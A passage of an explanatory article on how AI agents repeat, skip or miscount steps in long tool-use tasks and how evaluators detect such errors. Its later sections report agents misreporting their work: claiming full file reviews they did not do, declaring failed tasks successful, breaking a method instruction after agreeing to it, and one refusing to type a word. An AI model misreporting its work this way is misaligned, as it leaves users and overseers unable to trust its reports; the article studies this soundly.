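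Reasoning also changed how much a model could do in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and found the most words each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond six words. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If p were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

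To improve accuracy much, the extra text has to be one continuous solution. Sinha and colleagues also had Gemma3-12B produce many short answers and took the most common one, using as many tokens as a written-out solution would need, but this helped only slightly.

### An error rate that grows with position

A natural replacement for a constant p is an error rate that rises along the sequence. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that it rises in a straight line. Let ε₀ be the error rate at the start and g the amount by which it grows per step:

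```
ε(i) = ε₀ + g·i
P(no error in m steps) ≤ exp( −ε₀·m − g·m(m+1)/2 )
```

The second line follows from multiplying the chances of success, 1 − ε(i), across all steps and applying 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). Because of the m² term, long runs fail sooner than they would at a constant error rate.

The paper's main test is a puzzle in which a model puts 8 to 16 elements into a given order by swapping neighbours, and writes down the order after each swap. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30. A constant error rate fitted to the depth-10 result would predict 47% at depth 30. The formula with ε₀ = 0.02 and g = 0.001 gives 77% at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30.

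Guo and colleagues chose those two values to fit these data, so the close match is not independent confirmation. But over 5,000 puzzles, the rising rate accounted for 89% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 71% for the constant rate. A curved rise fitted slightly better still. Across twelve models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell to 50% at depths between 19 and 31.

Two features of the puzzle make it hard to attribute the decline to position. Deeper puzzles generally have more elements, so the model must track more at every step. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and report similar limits on other tasks where the size stays fixed. The model also has to find the swaps itself, whereas in the running sum it receives the plan. A cap of 8,192 output tokens may also have cut off some of the longest attempts.

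The proposed cause is that attention spreads over more text as a solution grows, leaving less for the latest state. In five open models, attention spread correlated negatively with accuracy, with coefficients between −0.68 and −0.74. Both change with depth, so they would probably correlate even without a causal link. Guo and colleagues estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors, and the rest would have to come from an effect they didn't measure.

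How soon a model fails depends heavily on what it has to do at each step, so 19 to 31 steps is not a general limit. GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 numbers, and gpt-oss-120b sometimes completed the 196 calls needed for MD5.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Comparing short tasks with long ones can mislead, because they may differ in more than length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, avoided this by giving models the same first steps in both. The task starts with a number x₀ and two lists of coefficients, and each step computes

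```
x_k = a_k · x_(k−1) + b_k
```

All values stay between 0 and 9. The 24-step version of each task is the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, tried 100 such tasks eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three further sets of tasks showed the same drop. The last set used gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task had 96 steps.

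The p^n formula assumes that p doesn't depend on n. Here p was lower in the longer task, and the extra errors were concentrated near the point where the short version ends. In one of the experiments, Qwen3-8B erred on 1.8% of its attempts at steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, and on 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of coefficients in the prompt. Lengthening the lists while still asking for only 24 values lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, although it added 144 tokens. Asking for all 48 values lowered it by another 1.3 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists caused about half of the drop. If this carries over to agents, an agent whose prompt names 48 invoices would handle even the first 24 less reliably, before the transcript has grown.

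Errors also became more frequent as a run went on. In the first experiment, the share of 48-step runs that stayed correct to the end was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been if the first half's error rate had continued through the second half. For gpt-oss-20b, the shortfall was 13.2 points.

### What success rates on whole tasks can show

Toby Ord applied the constant-rate idea to METR's data, in which a task's length is the time a person needs to complete it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, or risk of failing, for each minute of that time. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length it completes half the time, and the length it completes 80% of the time should be about a third of that. Ord later withdrew the idea, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task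 Goes On* that agents' hazards fall as they progress.

Zhao argues that the data can't support that conclusion either. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and half carry 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most runs on the riskier tasks have failed, and the average among the remaining runs has fallen to 1.5%, although the risk in each task hasn't changed. Zhao proves that curves like METR's are equally compatible with a risk that rises within every task.

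METR's tasks seem to vary in this way. When a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent, a figure Zhao takes from Nguyen and Fithian. Repeated attempts could show how the hazard changes within a task, but only if the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. The experiments with the 24-step and 48-step versions contradict that assumption, at least for the two models tested.

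Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the running-sum test on the frontier models of late 2026. In two benchmarks from the first half of 2026, older models completed a smaller share of tasks as the tasks got longer. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of computer tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model finished more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lengthened tasks in four stages. In its simulated physical environment, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 7% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 96% to 4%. In both benchmarks, longer tasks can also contain harder steps, so these figures don't give an error rate per step.

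### What a model can compute in one pass

Computer scientists have also studied which problems a language model could solve in principle. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer can process all parts of the text at once, but the layers run one after another. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps that depend on earlier steps the model can carry out for each token, however long the prompt is.

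Some questions about a list can be answered with few steps that depend on earlier ones. An agent can check whether it has already looked up invoice C by comparing C with all earlier calls at once. It can count finished invoices by marking all the successful calls at once and adding up the marks. Sinha and colleagues explain that adding a list of numbers is in a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem in this class for lists of any length, provided that each circuit element can test whether enough of its inputs are on.

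Composing permutations is harder because the order matters. With three cups in a row, swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in reverse order, so counting how often each swap occurred isn't enough. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. That takes three rounds for 8 swaps and eight rounds for 196, and the number keeps growing with the length of the list. With five or more objects, nobody knows a method that needs only a fixed number of rounds, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

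Writing down intermediate steps gets around the limit, because the model runs through all its layers again for each new token and can use everything it has already written. If it writes down the arrangement after every swap, it only has to apply one swap to the latest arrangement. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, shows that with enough written steps, a transformer can solve problems believed to be out of reach for a single pass, up to every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

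Sinha and colleagues tried a harder version of their task, in which the model multiplies 2×2 matrices instead of adding numbers. Like permutations, matrix products depend on order and probably lie outside TC⁰. Even the largest models could not multiply two matrices without reasoning, but they could multiply many more with it.

But the theory explains little about failures on easy lists, because it describes what some transformer could do, not what a particular model has learned. Adding seven numbers is well within TC⁰, yet DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do it reliably in one reply. The limits also concern lists that grow without bound. Eight rounds would be enough to combine 196 swaps, and large models have dozens of layers.

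An agent in a tool-use loop also writes intermediate steps, because its calls and their results stay in the transcript. The MD5 agent only has to look up the four newest words and put them in the right places, rather than work through 64 rounds internally. The invoice agent only has to check membership, count and add. The theory gives a good reason to write the state down when it depends on a chain of ordered changes. Failures on simpler lists must come from what models have learned or how they use their transcript.

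### The file-lock experiment

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, separated two ways that reasoning might help an agent. Writing it might help the agent work out its next call, or the agent might consult it later as a note.

Their agent manages three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first observation shows which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock of a random file and announces which one, but not whether it is now locked. The agent has at most eight turns, with one command per turn.

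The transcript keeps all observations and commands in every condition, so a program can always reconstruct the state of the locks. A lock's current state depends only on its last stated value and whether the number of switches since then is odd or even. This is also a counting problem that a single pass could solve in principle.

The violation rate is the share of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked file. Qwen3-8B's rate was 22.8% without reasoning and between 1.4% and 2.3% with reasoning before each command, depending on how much of the earlier reasoning the harness kept. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 15.2% without reasoning and between 3.4% and 4.8% with it.

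Keeping earlier reasoning made little difference in these short runs. For Qwen3-8B, it lowered the violation rate by half a percentage point, which could be chance. It mattered more over sixteen turns with seven switches:

| Qwen3-8B, sixteen turns | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 28.5% |
| Reasoning, with only the commands kept from earlier replies | 4.6% |
| Reasoning, with the visible text of earlier replies kept | 4.8% |
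| Reasoning, with all earlier reasoning kept | 1.7% |

Keeping earlier reasoning in the transcript also helped when the model did not reason before its next command. Mouseli and Moayedi had Qwen3-8B choose the next command without reasoning first in 400 saved decisions. It made 5.25 violations per 100 decisions when the transcript contained only earlier commands, and 1.25 when it contained the full earlier reasoning. Part of this reduction came from the model trying fewer moves.

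The benefit depended on the content of the reasoning. On another 400 saved prompts, Qwen3-8B's own reasoning cut the violation rate from 49% to 6%. The rate was 47% when a row of dots of the same length replaced the reasoning, and 82% when reasoning from a different episode replaced it. An accurate table of every file's lock status and location lowered the rate only to 32%, so the agent still often moved files that the table listed as locked.

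In the eight-turn runs without reasoning, 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files concerned a file that the transcript described as locked and whose state had not changed since. In these cases the agent failed to apply the rule to a state given in the transcript, rather than losing track of the file. The drop from 22.8% is therefore mostly evidence that reasoning helps an agent act on the state, rather than that it helps the agent track it.

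### Notes that go out of date

A separate test of tracking, more direct than the last, suggests that an old note can cause errors once the state has changed. Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 points at which a note in an earlier reply correctly described a log file as unlocked. They then announced a switch that locked the file, making the note wrong. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when the note was in the transcript, and in 10 when the harness had removed it.

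When the model reasoned and the note was still there, it moved the file in 21 cases. In all 21, the background job had switched the same file at least once before, and the model wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. It may have mistaken the new announcement for an earlier one. In a fresh set of runs, labelling each announcement with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4", cut these errors from 26 to 13. Without reasoning, the labels had no clear effect.

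The next command depended strongly on the reasoning before it, even when the transcript contradicted that reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi prepared pairs of transcripts that differed only in whether one file started out locked, then swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning written for the locked version, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. An agent that loses its place in its reasoning will probably carry the error into its next call, even though the correct record is still in the transcript.

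### Why losing earlier reasoning ruined the MD5 runs

Removing earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's score in the lock task by half a percentage point, but it made gpt-oss-120b's MD5 runs fail. Task length explains part of the difference. The benefit of keeping old reasoning grew from 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points between eight and sixteen turns, and MD5 requires all 196 calls to be right. If each call added a 2.8% risk of error, fewer than 1% of runs would succeed. But length can't explain all of it, because Pai and Xian's agent usually failed within 12 to 24 calls when they moved the reasoning into the visible reply. With a 2.8% risk per call, about half of the runs would get through 24 calls.

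The tasks also differ in how easily the agent can recover the state. In the lock task, it must review a few announcements. In the running sum, where Qwen3 models did well at turn 100 without their earlier reasoning, every reply states the current total. The MD5 transcript has no line giving the current state, so without notes the agent must infer the next round and the place of each word before each call. Notes are also more useful in the MD5 task than in the lock task, because only the agent's own calls change the state, so a correct note stays correct until the agent acts on it.

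The results may also differ because the models normally run with different transcript formats. Qwen3's standard prompt format removes earlier reasoning by default, so Qwen3-8B was running as usual when Mouseli and Moayedi removed it. For gpt-oss-120b, the altered transcript may have been unfamiliar. This would also explain the runs in which the same text was still visible elsewhere in the prompt, which neither the length of the task nor the loss of notes can explain. Running the MD5 job on a Qwen3 model with and without its earlier reasoning would help separate the effects of task and format, but nobody has reported such a test.

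## How a repeat, skip or miscount shows in the final answer

People who give an agent a long job often see only its final answer. For the eight invoices, the correct answer is a total of 360 and a mean of 45. An error in the calls may change both numbers, one of them or neither.

### The invoice job with errors in it

Suppose the agent adds up every amount it receives and does the arithmetic correctly. If it looks up C twice, it adds 30 twice and reports 390. If it skips F, it reports 300. Neither number looks wrong to a user who doesn't know the amounts.

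Skips and repeats can offset each other in the call count, the total or both. An agent that skips D and looks up C twice makes eight calls, as many as in the correct run, but reports 350 instead of 360. An agent that skips D and looks up both A and C twice makes nine calls but reports 360, because the extra 10 and 30 replace the missing 40. An agent that skips D and E and repeats C and F makes eight calls and reports 360, so none of its four errors can be detected from the call count or the total.

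The quantities d(x) and r(x), the completed and required lookups of invoice x, explain why. If v(x) is the invoice's amount, then:

```
error in the total            = sum over x of (d(x) − r(x)) · v(x)
error in the number of calls  = sum over x of (d(x) − r(x))
```

Each repeat adds a positive term and each skip a negative one, so either sum can be zero even when the run contains errors.

A miscount can make the answer wrong even when every call was correct. If the agent has the correct total of 360 but counts seven invoices instead of eight, it reports a mean of 51.43. A user who sees both numbers can divide 360 by 51.43 to find that the agent used a count of seven. The mean can also be right when the total is wrong. An agent that skips D and E gets a total of 270 from six invoices, which gives the correct mean of 45.

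Customer-service agents also reach correct results by faulty procedures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites an analysis by Cao and colleagues, who found that agents broke a procedural rule in 27% to 78% of the runs a benchmark had scored as successes, for example by bypassing a required policy check.

### What each kind of output reveals

The table compares five outputs that a user might request from the same runs, assuming that the agent makes any repeated call immediately after the original.

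| Output | Correct run | C twice | F skipped | D skipped, C twice | D skipped, A and C twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 360 | 390 | 300 | 350 | 360 |
| Number of calls | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Largest amount | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Set of invoices seen | A to H | A to H | F missing | D missing | D missing |
| Letters in call order | ABCDEFGH | ABCCDEFGH | ABCDEGH | ABCCEFGH | AABCCEFGH |

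The largest amount is the least informative answer. It changes only if the agent skips H, so it does not reveal any repeats, or seven of the eight possible single skips. A set reveals every skip but no repeats, because it lists each member once.

The ordered string shows all the errors here, and would also show two invoices processed in the wrong order, because each invoice has its own letter. If the agent instead presses the same button eight times and records a P for each press, the string shows only the number of presses.

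### Repeated reads and repeated writes

When the job changes a database, the effect of a repeat depends on the operation. Looking up C twice is harmless if the agent adds the amount only once, but a second payment takes another 30 out of the account.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the same state as doing it once. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on six simulated services with both idempotent and non-idempotent operations. Refunding a charge is idempotent there, as is a database command that updates a row if it exists and creates it otherwise. Sending an email, opening a ticket and starting a software deployment are not, so each extra call creates another one.

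The final state of a database can hide even a harmful repeat. If an agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one charge, the final balance is correct, but the customer was missing that money until the refund. Li therefore counts every effect during a run, including those the agent later undid. The agent's own account is little help, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs with a duplicated write.

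A skipped write leaves no trace of its own. If the agent never pays F, the database lists F as unpaid, as it would if nobody had asked for the payment. A user can recognise the skip only by comparing the database with the original list.

### Errors in a carried value

An uncorrected error in a running total carries through to the final answer, like the ten that Serval added to the counter. If the agent writes 110 instead of 100 after invoice D, it reports a final total of 370 instead of 360.

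How far an error spreads depends on how later steps use the value. If the agent is keeping a running maximum and writes 45 after D, the 50 from E replaces it and the error disappears. If it writes 90, the error stays until the end, because no invoice is that large. If the agent uses its counter to assign each invoice a serial number, one missed increment at D gives C and D the same number and makes five of the eight numbers wrong.

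A wrong value can also change which operations the agent performs. Suppose it must pay the invoices in order and stop before the total exceeds 250. It should pay A to F, for a total of 210, and stop because G would bring the total to 280. If it adds E's amount twice, its total after E is 200 instead of 150. F would then appear to bring the total to 260, so the miscount causes the agent to skip F.

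### Progress reports during the job

Agents also describe their own work in status messages and a closing summary. If these descriptions were reliable, a user could learn from them about a skipped item even when the answer didn't show it. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested whether models can identify what stage a task has reached.

They started from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. In its telecom tasks, for example, the agent helps to repair a phone's connection. Wang and colleagues left the tasks, tools and policies alone and added one instruction. Every message to the customer had to end with one of four tags:

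- NEEDS_INFO while the agent is still gathering information
- READY when it is about to act but nothing has changed yet
- POST_OBS when something has changed but the task is unfinished
- COMPLETED when nothing remains to be done

A program finds the true stage at a given message by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and reading its state. It does this before looking at the model's tag. The task counts as complete when the environment passes the benchmark's checks. In 20 tasks, the agent must also have transferred the customer to a human. The environment's state doesn't show whether the stage is NEEDS_INFO or READY, so the program accepts either tag before the first change to that state.

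Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Four of them wrote a tag in 0.6% to 10.1% of the messages that required one, and the other seven did so in at least 93.2%. The table shows how often four generations of OpenAI models gave the correct stage.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrapper removed | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
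| GPT-6 Astra, wrapper removed | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

Of the models in the last two rows, GPT-6 Astra put every reply inside JSON, a structured data format, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about a third of its replies. The study's strict parser rejected these replies, so GPT-6 Astra's official score is 0% at every stage. Wang and colleagues then removed the wrapper and read the tags inside. The resulting figures show which stage the model named, but a harness that expected the prescribed format would have received no usable report from GPT-6 Astra.

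GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 usually reported the stage of a task correctly at the start and end, but almost always got it wrong in the middle. Five models were least accurate in the middle. In 82% to 90% of their wrong but well-formed mid-task tags, they reported a stage before the first change, and in the rest they reported completion too early. The errors also came in runs. In 67% of GPT-4.1's conversations with at least two mid-task reports, all of those reports were wrong.

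GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem. It never misreported an unfinished task, but when a task was complete, it named an earlier stage more than half the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 also did worse on completed tasks than on unfinished ones.

GPT-6 Astra's errors at completion follow a pattern. It never wrote COMPLETED after transferring a customer to a human (0 of 18 reports). In the other tasks, it never wrote COMPLETED before the customer had said something like "it works now" (0 of 42). All 65 of its correct completion reports came from the remaining 75, where the customer had said this and was not transferred. The model may have used COMPLETED to mean that the customer's problem was solved and confirmed, while the benchmark required only that the phone be in the right state. The evidence is indirect, because a keyword search identified the customers' confirmations.

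### Missing reports and wrong reports

Conversations in τ²-bench reach some stages more often than others, and a program can't tell the first two stages apart. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. In one, the user wants to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. Each script includes all the earlier turns, so every model continues from the same history. Each task has four points where the model must report, one for each stage, and one more where it should make a tool call without reporting.

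StageIF separates four ways to fail. After the agent has moved the meeting, it should say that the participants still need notifying and add the tag for an unfinished task. It may instead:

- call the notification tool without reporting
- write the sentence but omit the tag
- write a malformed tag
- write a valid tag for the wrong stage

For six of the seven models in the main comparison, reports were 29 to 89 percentage points more accurate after the task was finished than before. Qwen3.5-35B's reports were correct 97.9% of the time at the end but only 2.9% of the time after the first completed step. GPT-5.5 was the exception, with similar accuracy before and after completion.

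The main kind of failure differed between the two tests. In τ²-bench, nearly all mid-task errors by GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were valid tags for the wrong stage. In StageIF, most of the decline came from missing tags and tool calls made in place of a report. Wrong stages accounted for 13.6 percentage points after the first completed step and less than two elsewhere. A single accuracy figure would not separate missing reports from errors in tracking progress.

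### A wrong report and a wrong record

A wrong tag doesn't establish that the model has lost track of the task, as Wang and colleagues point out about their τ²-bench results. In one conversation they observed, GPT-5.5 twice reported that it had changed nothing when it already had, and it still completed the task. They also found that telling the models the true stage in the prompt closed little or none of the gap in StageIF, so not knowing the stage can't be the main reason for those failures.

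The models' reports also changed when the task's actual stage stayed the same. In another StageIF test, the researchers removed the tool for the last step and told the model that another system was responsible for that step. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, possibly because the models were reporting that their own share of the work was done.

The mid-task errors in τ²-bench could have a similar cause. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 most often got every mid-task report wrong in tasks with several faults to repair. A model about to start on the second fault might choose READY because it is about to act, even though READY is defined to mean that nothing has changed yet. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

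A correct tag is also weak evidence that the agent's record is accurate. In a job with eight payments, POST_OBS is the correct tag after the first payment and after the seventh, so an agent could report it correctly throughout without knowing that it had skipped D.

The model's reports matter more when the harness acts on them. In 13 of the 17 agent frameworks that Wang and colleagues examined, a signal from the model normally determines whether a run continues. In one telecom run that required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second, the model declared the task done at 27.5. The harness stopped, so the remaining work was skipped.

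In a separate test with eight models, the task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower with a harness that relied on stage tags than with one that stopped when the model made no tool call. With the tag-based harness, missing tags ended 22.7% of runs, while false claims of completion ended only 1.6%. The two harnesses also gave the models different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

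### Claims that every item is done

A user would expect the closing summary to mention skipped items. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in a table with the host cities of three conferences over seven years. The agent declared the table complete when only 8 of the 21 cells were filled.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens in file reviews. They gave twelve models five jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service or checking 240 mathematical proofs, and asked them to state how they had scoped the review. Most models ran in their makers' coding agents. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model, which is generous because a search result could be enough.

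In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them "in full". Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules of a payments service, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them. The researchers had planted a defect in one of those 46, and the agent missed it.

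Some misleading summaries contained no false statement. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not read 85 of them. A reader can easily mistake a count of files listed or compiled for a count of files reviewed.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

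Smyth and colleagues then required six of the models to divide the work among subagents, which the main agent starts and directs. The average share of files read rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of runs with explicit false claims fell from 34.5% to 16.3%. There were fewer gaps to report, but when a review was still incomplete, the summary concealed the gap in 93.8% of cases, up from 80.7% without subagents.

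It is unclear how many of these agents had lost track of what they had read. An agent that has opened one file out of 240 has little to keep track of, and all the material fitted within the context windows of the models from the large commercial developers. At least one agent kept an accurate record. In another run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of them, gave the number from each folder, and named 113 unread proofs as the main gap. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward summaries that look complete, but they didn't test this. They also designed the jobs to bring out the behaviour, after simpler ones didn't do so reliably, so the rates don't apply to agent work in general.

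*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* sampled 435 work reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also classified 339 such claims that agents had admitted after a user objected. Of these, 32% overstated how complete the work was and 3% gave wrong quantities. Miscounts may be rarer, but users may also notice them less often, since a broken feature is more obvious than a count that is off by one.

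Agents seem less likely to claim success after a failed run when someone else can check the result. Advani examined 1,730 failed τ²-bench runs by eight models. The agent's closing message claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, but in only 3% of the failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer can see whether the phone works. The domains differ in other ways too, so the customer's check may not be the only reason for the gap.

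An agent can also misdescribe how it worked without skipping anything. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told older models to open each file individually and not to use scripts. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then processed the files in a single batch. This broke the instruction about method but wasn't necessarily a skip, since a batch may well cover every file. Nine people who read only the agents' text recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the instruction.

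## How evaluation suites detect these errors

An agent can repeat or skip an operation without the error showing in its answer or closing summary, so an evaluator may need to check the tool calls themselves or what they changed. A simple early test of this kind asks an agent to type a word, making one tool call per letter.

### One tool call per letter

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, released its Typewriter tasks in December 2023. The agent receives a word, types it on "virtual paper" and stops. The words range from "a" and "cat" to "keyboard" and "communication". One version provides a single tool, `type_letter`, which takes a letter as its argument. The other provides 26 tools without arguments, one for each letter. In LangChain's *Typewriter* guide for the single-tool version, a successful call returns only "OK". The agent never sees the paper, so it has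 to work out from its own calls how much it has typed. The scorer compares the final typed string with the word.

LangChain's *Benchmarking Agent Tool Use* (2023) reports results for Claude 2.1, Mixtral 8x7B, a Mistral 7B that another company had tuned for tool calls, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With one tool, most of the commercial models did about equally well, but Mistral 7B could not reliably make more than one call in a row. When asked to type "aaa", it typed the first letter, then wrote "a" as ordinary text together with a malformed call for the letter "b", and the run ended with two of the three letters skipped.

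With 26 tools, the OpenAI models did much worse. On "aaaa", GPT-4 typed the four letters and then typed four more. The model providers' servers also returned frequent internal errors during this test, so losing count may explain only part of the drop. Other failures were unrelated to state tracking. One agent refused to type "keyboard", and GPT-4 failed to recognise "head" as the word it had to type.

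LangChain's *Benchmark All Tasks* covers nine later models, including Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo. The newest of these are from April 2024, and LangChain does not seem to have published results for any more recent model.

Words with repeated letters are harder to type correctly. An agent typing "cat" can tell which letter comes next from the last one it typed, but to type "aaaa" it has to count its calls. A tendency to copy earlier text, like the one Gumaan measured in small models, would also make the agent more likely to type another "a" when it should stop.

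Such words are also hard to score. Under the exact-repeat rule of Chen and colleagues, a perfect run on "aaaa" contains three repeats, because the second, third and fourth steps have the same call and observation as the first. To distinguish the required fourth call from an unnecessary fifth, the scorer needs the required count, r(a) = 4.

Typewriter may also test state tracking less than it appears to. In LangChain's sample runs on "abc", the model issues all three calls in a single response, and the harness executes them in order. A model that does this never has to work out from the transcript which letters it has already typed.

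### CodeGym

CodeGym, the collection on which Chen and colleagues measured repeats, allows at most one call per step and has far more varied tasks. Du, Gong and colleagues built it mainly to train agents (*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, 2026). They took programming problems with known solutions and had a language model turn pieces of each solution into tools. The agent must reach the answer by calling these tools and may not write code.

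One problem is to find the number closest to K in a hidden sorted list. The agent can ask for K and the length of the list, look up the number at a given position, and submit an answer. In the paper's example, the list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and K is 8. The agent asks for K and the length, looks up the third, first and second positions, which hold 9, 2 and 5, and submits 9.

Because a language model writes each environment, some crash and others lack a tool that the task requires. To find these, Du and colleagues have a model write 30 test inputs per environment, compute the correct outputs with the original solution, and drop invalid tests. A model then writes ten programs that try to solve the task using only the tools. If at least one program passes every test within the time and memory limits, they keep the environment. The successful program, called the oracle, also shows how many calls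 a solution takes.

Du and colleagues then keep only tasks on which the oracle makes between 10 and 256 calls, in environments with at least four different tools. They also drop any task that Qwen2.5-32B solves more than once in four attempts. This leaves 86,165 tasks in 13,116 environments. The oracle makes 44 calls per task on average.

CodeGym scores a run 1 if the submitted answer is right and 0 otherwise, so a repeated or skipped operation lowers the score only if it makes the answer wrong. Reinforcement learning on this score raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy in unseen CodeGym environments from 30.1% to 81.0%, and its average on six other benchmarks from 42.3 to 49.6. Training the same model to imitate 10,000 of the oracles' runs raised its CodeGym accuracy to 65.6% but lowered its average on the other benchmarks to 41.3.

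A count of tool calls includes repeated calls as well as useful ones, so a rise in the count doesn't necessarily mean that agents are learning to carry out every step. During reinforcement learning, agents made more calls, and the average moved closer to the oracle's. But the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, made the most calls, and its traces showed that it often called the same tool again with identical arguments after an unsatisfactory result.

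A low call count is just as ambiguous, because an agent that seems to skip many steps when compared with the oracle's trace may have done the same work without tools. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, made far fewer calls than the oracle. Models of this kind sometimes work out the answer in their reasoning once they have all the inputs. Du and colleagues wrote harder tasks to discourage this, with longer lists and larger numbers, but a large gap remained.

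### Four things a scorer can check

LangChain's *Introduction* to its tests describes scorers that check the agent's answer, the final state of the environment, or the list of tools it called. A scorer can also check a log of every effect a service carried out, as Li did to count duplicated writes.

These checks can give different results for the same run. LangChain's *Typewriter* guide for the 26-tool version includes a sample run in which the agent types "abc" correctly but gives "abcabcabc" as its answer. The run passes the check on final state but fails the check on the final answer.

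A short payment job illustrates all four checks. An agent must pay invoices A, B and C, worth 10, 20 and 30, once each from an account holding 100, then report the total. The first payment for B goes through, but the reply times out.

| Step | Call | Observation | Effect on the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay(A) | paid, balance 90 | −10 |
| 2 | pay(B) | timeout | −20 |
| 3 | pay(B) | paid, balance 50 | −20 |
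| 4 | refund(B) | refunded, balance 70 | +20 |
| 5 | pay(C) | paid, balance 40 | −30 |

The agent tries B again, notices that the balance is 20 too low, reverses one payment and continues. It then reports that it has paid three invoices, 60 in total.

| What the scorer checks | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | three invoices, total 60 | pass |
| Final state | balance 40, all three invoices paid | pass |
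| Trace, compared with A, B, C | pay(B) at step 3 instead of pay(C) | fail |
| Effect log | two payments for B, one later refunded | fail |

Checks of the trace and the effect log both fail the run, but a trace check that allows a retry after an error would accept step 3, because step 2 appears to have failed. It would then flag the refund, even though the refund corrected the account. Only the effect log shows that step 3 paid B a second time.

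When an agent adds up eight invoices, however, an effect log would be empty because looking up an amount changes nothing. An evaluator needs the trace to find repeated or skipped lookups.

Checking an agent's answer requires only the correct answer. Checking state requires an environment that a program can read and reset. Using an effect log requires a service that records each operation it performs, even when its reply never reaches the agent.

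A trace check needs a correct trace to compare against, and many tasks have several. In the CodeGym example, the agent could have submitted 9 after looking up only the third and second positions. The list is sorted and 8 lies between 5 and 9, so no other number in the list can be closer to 8. A strict comparison with the published run would count this shorter run as having skipped a lookup.

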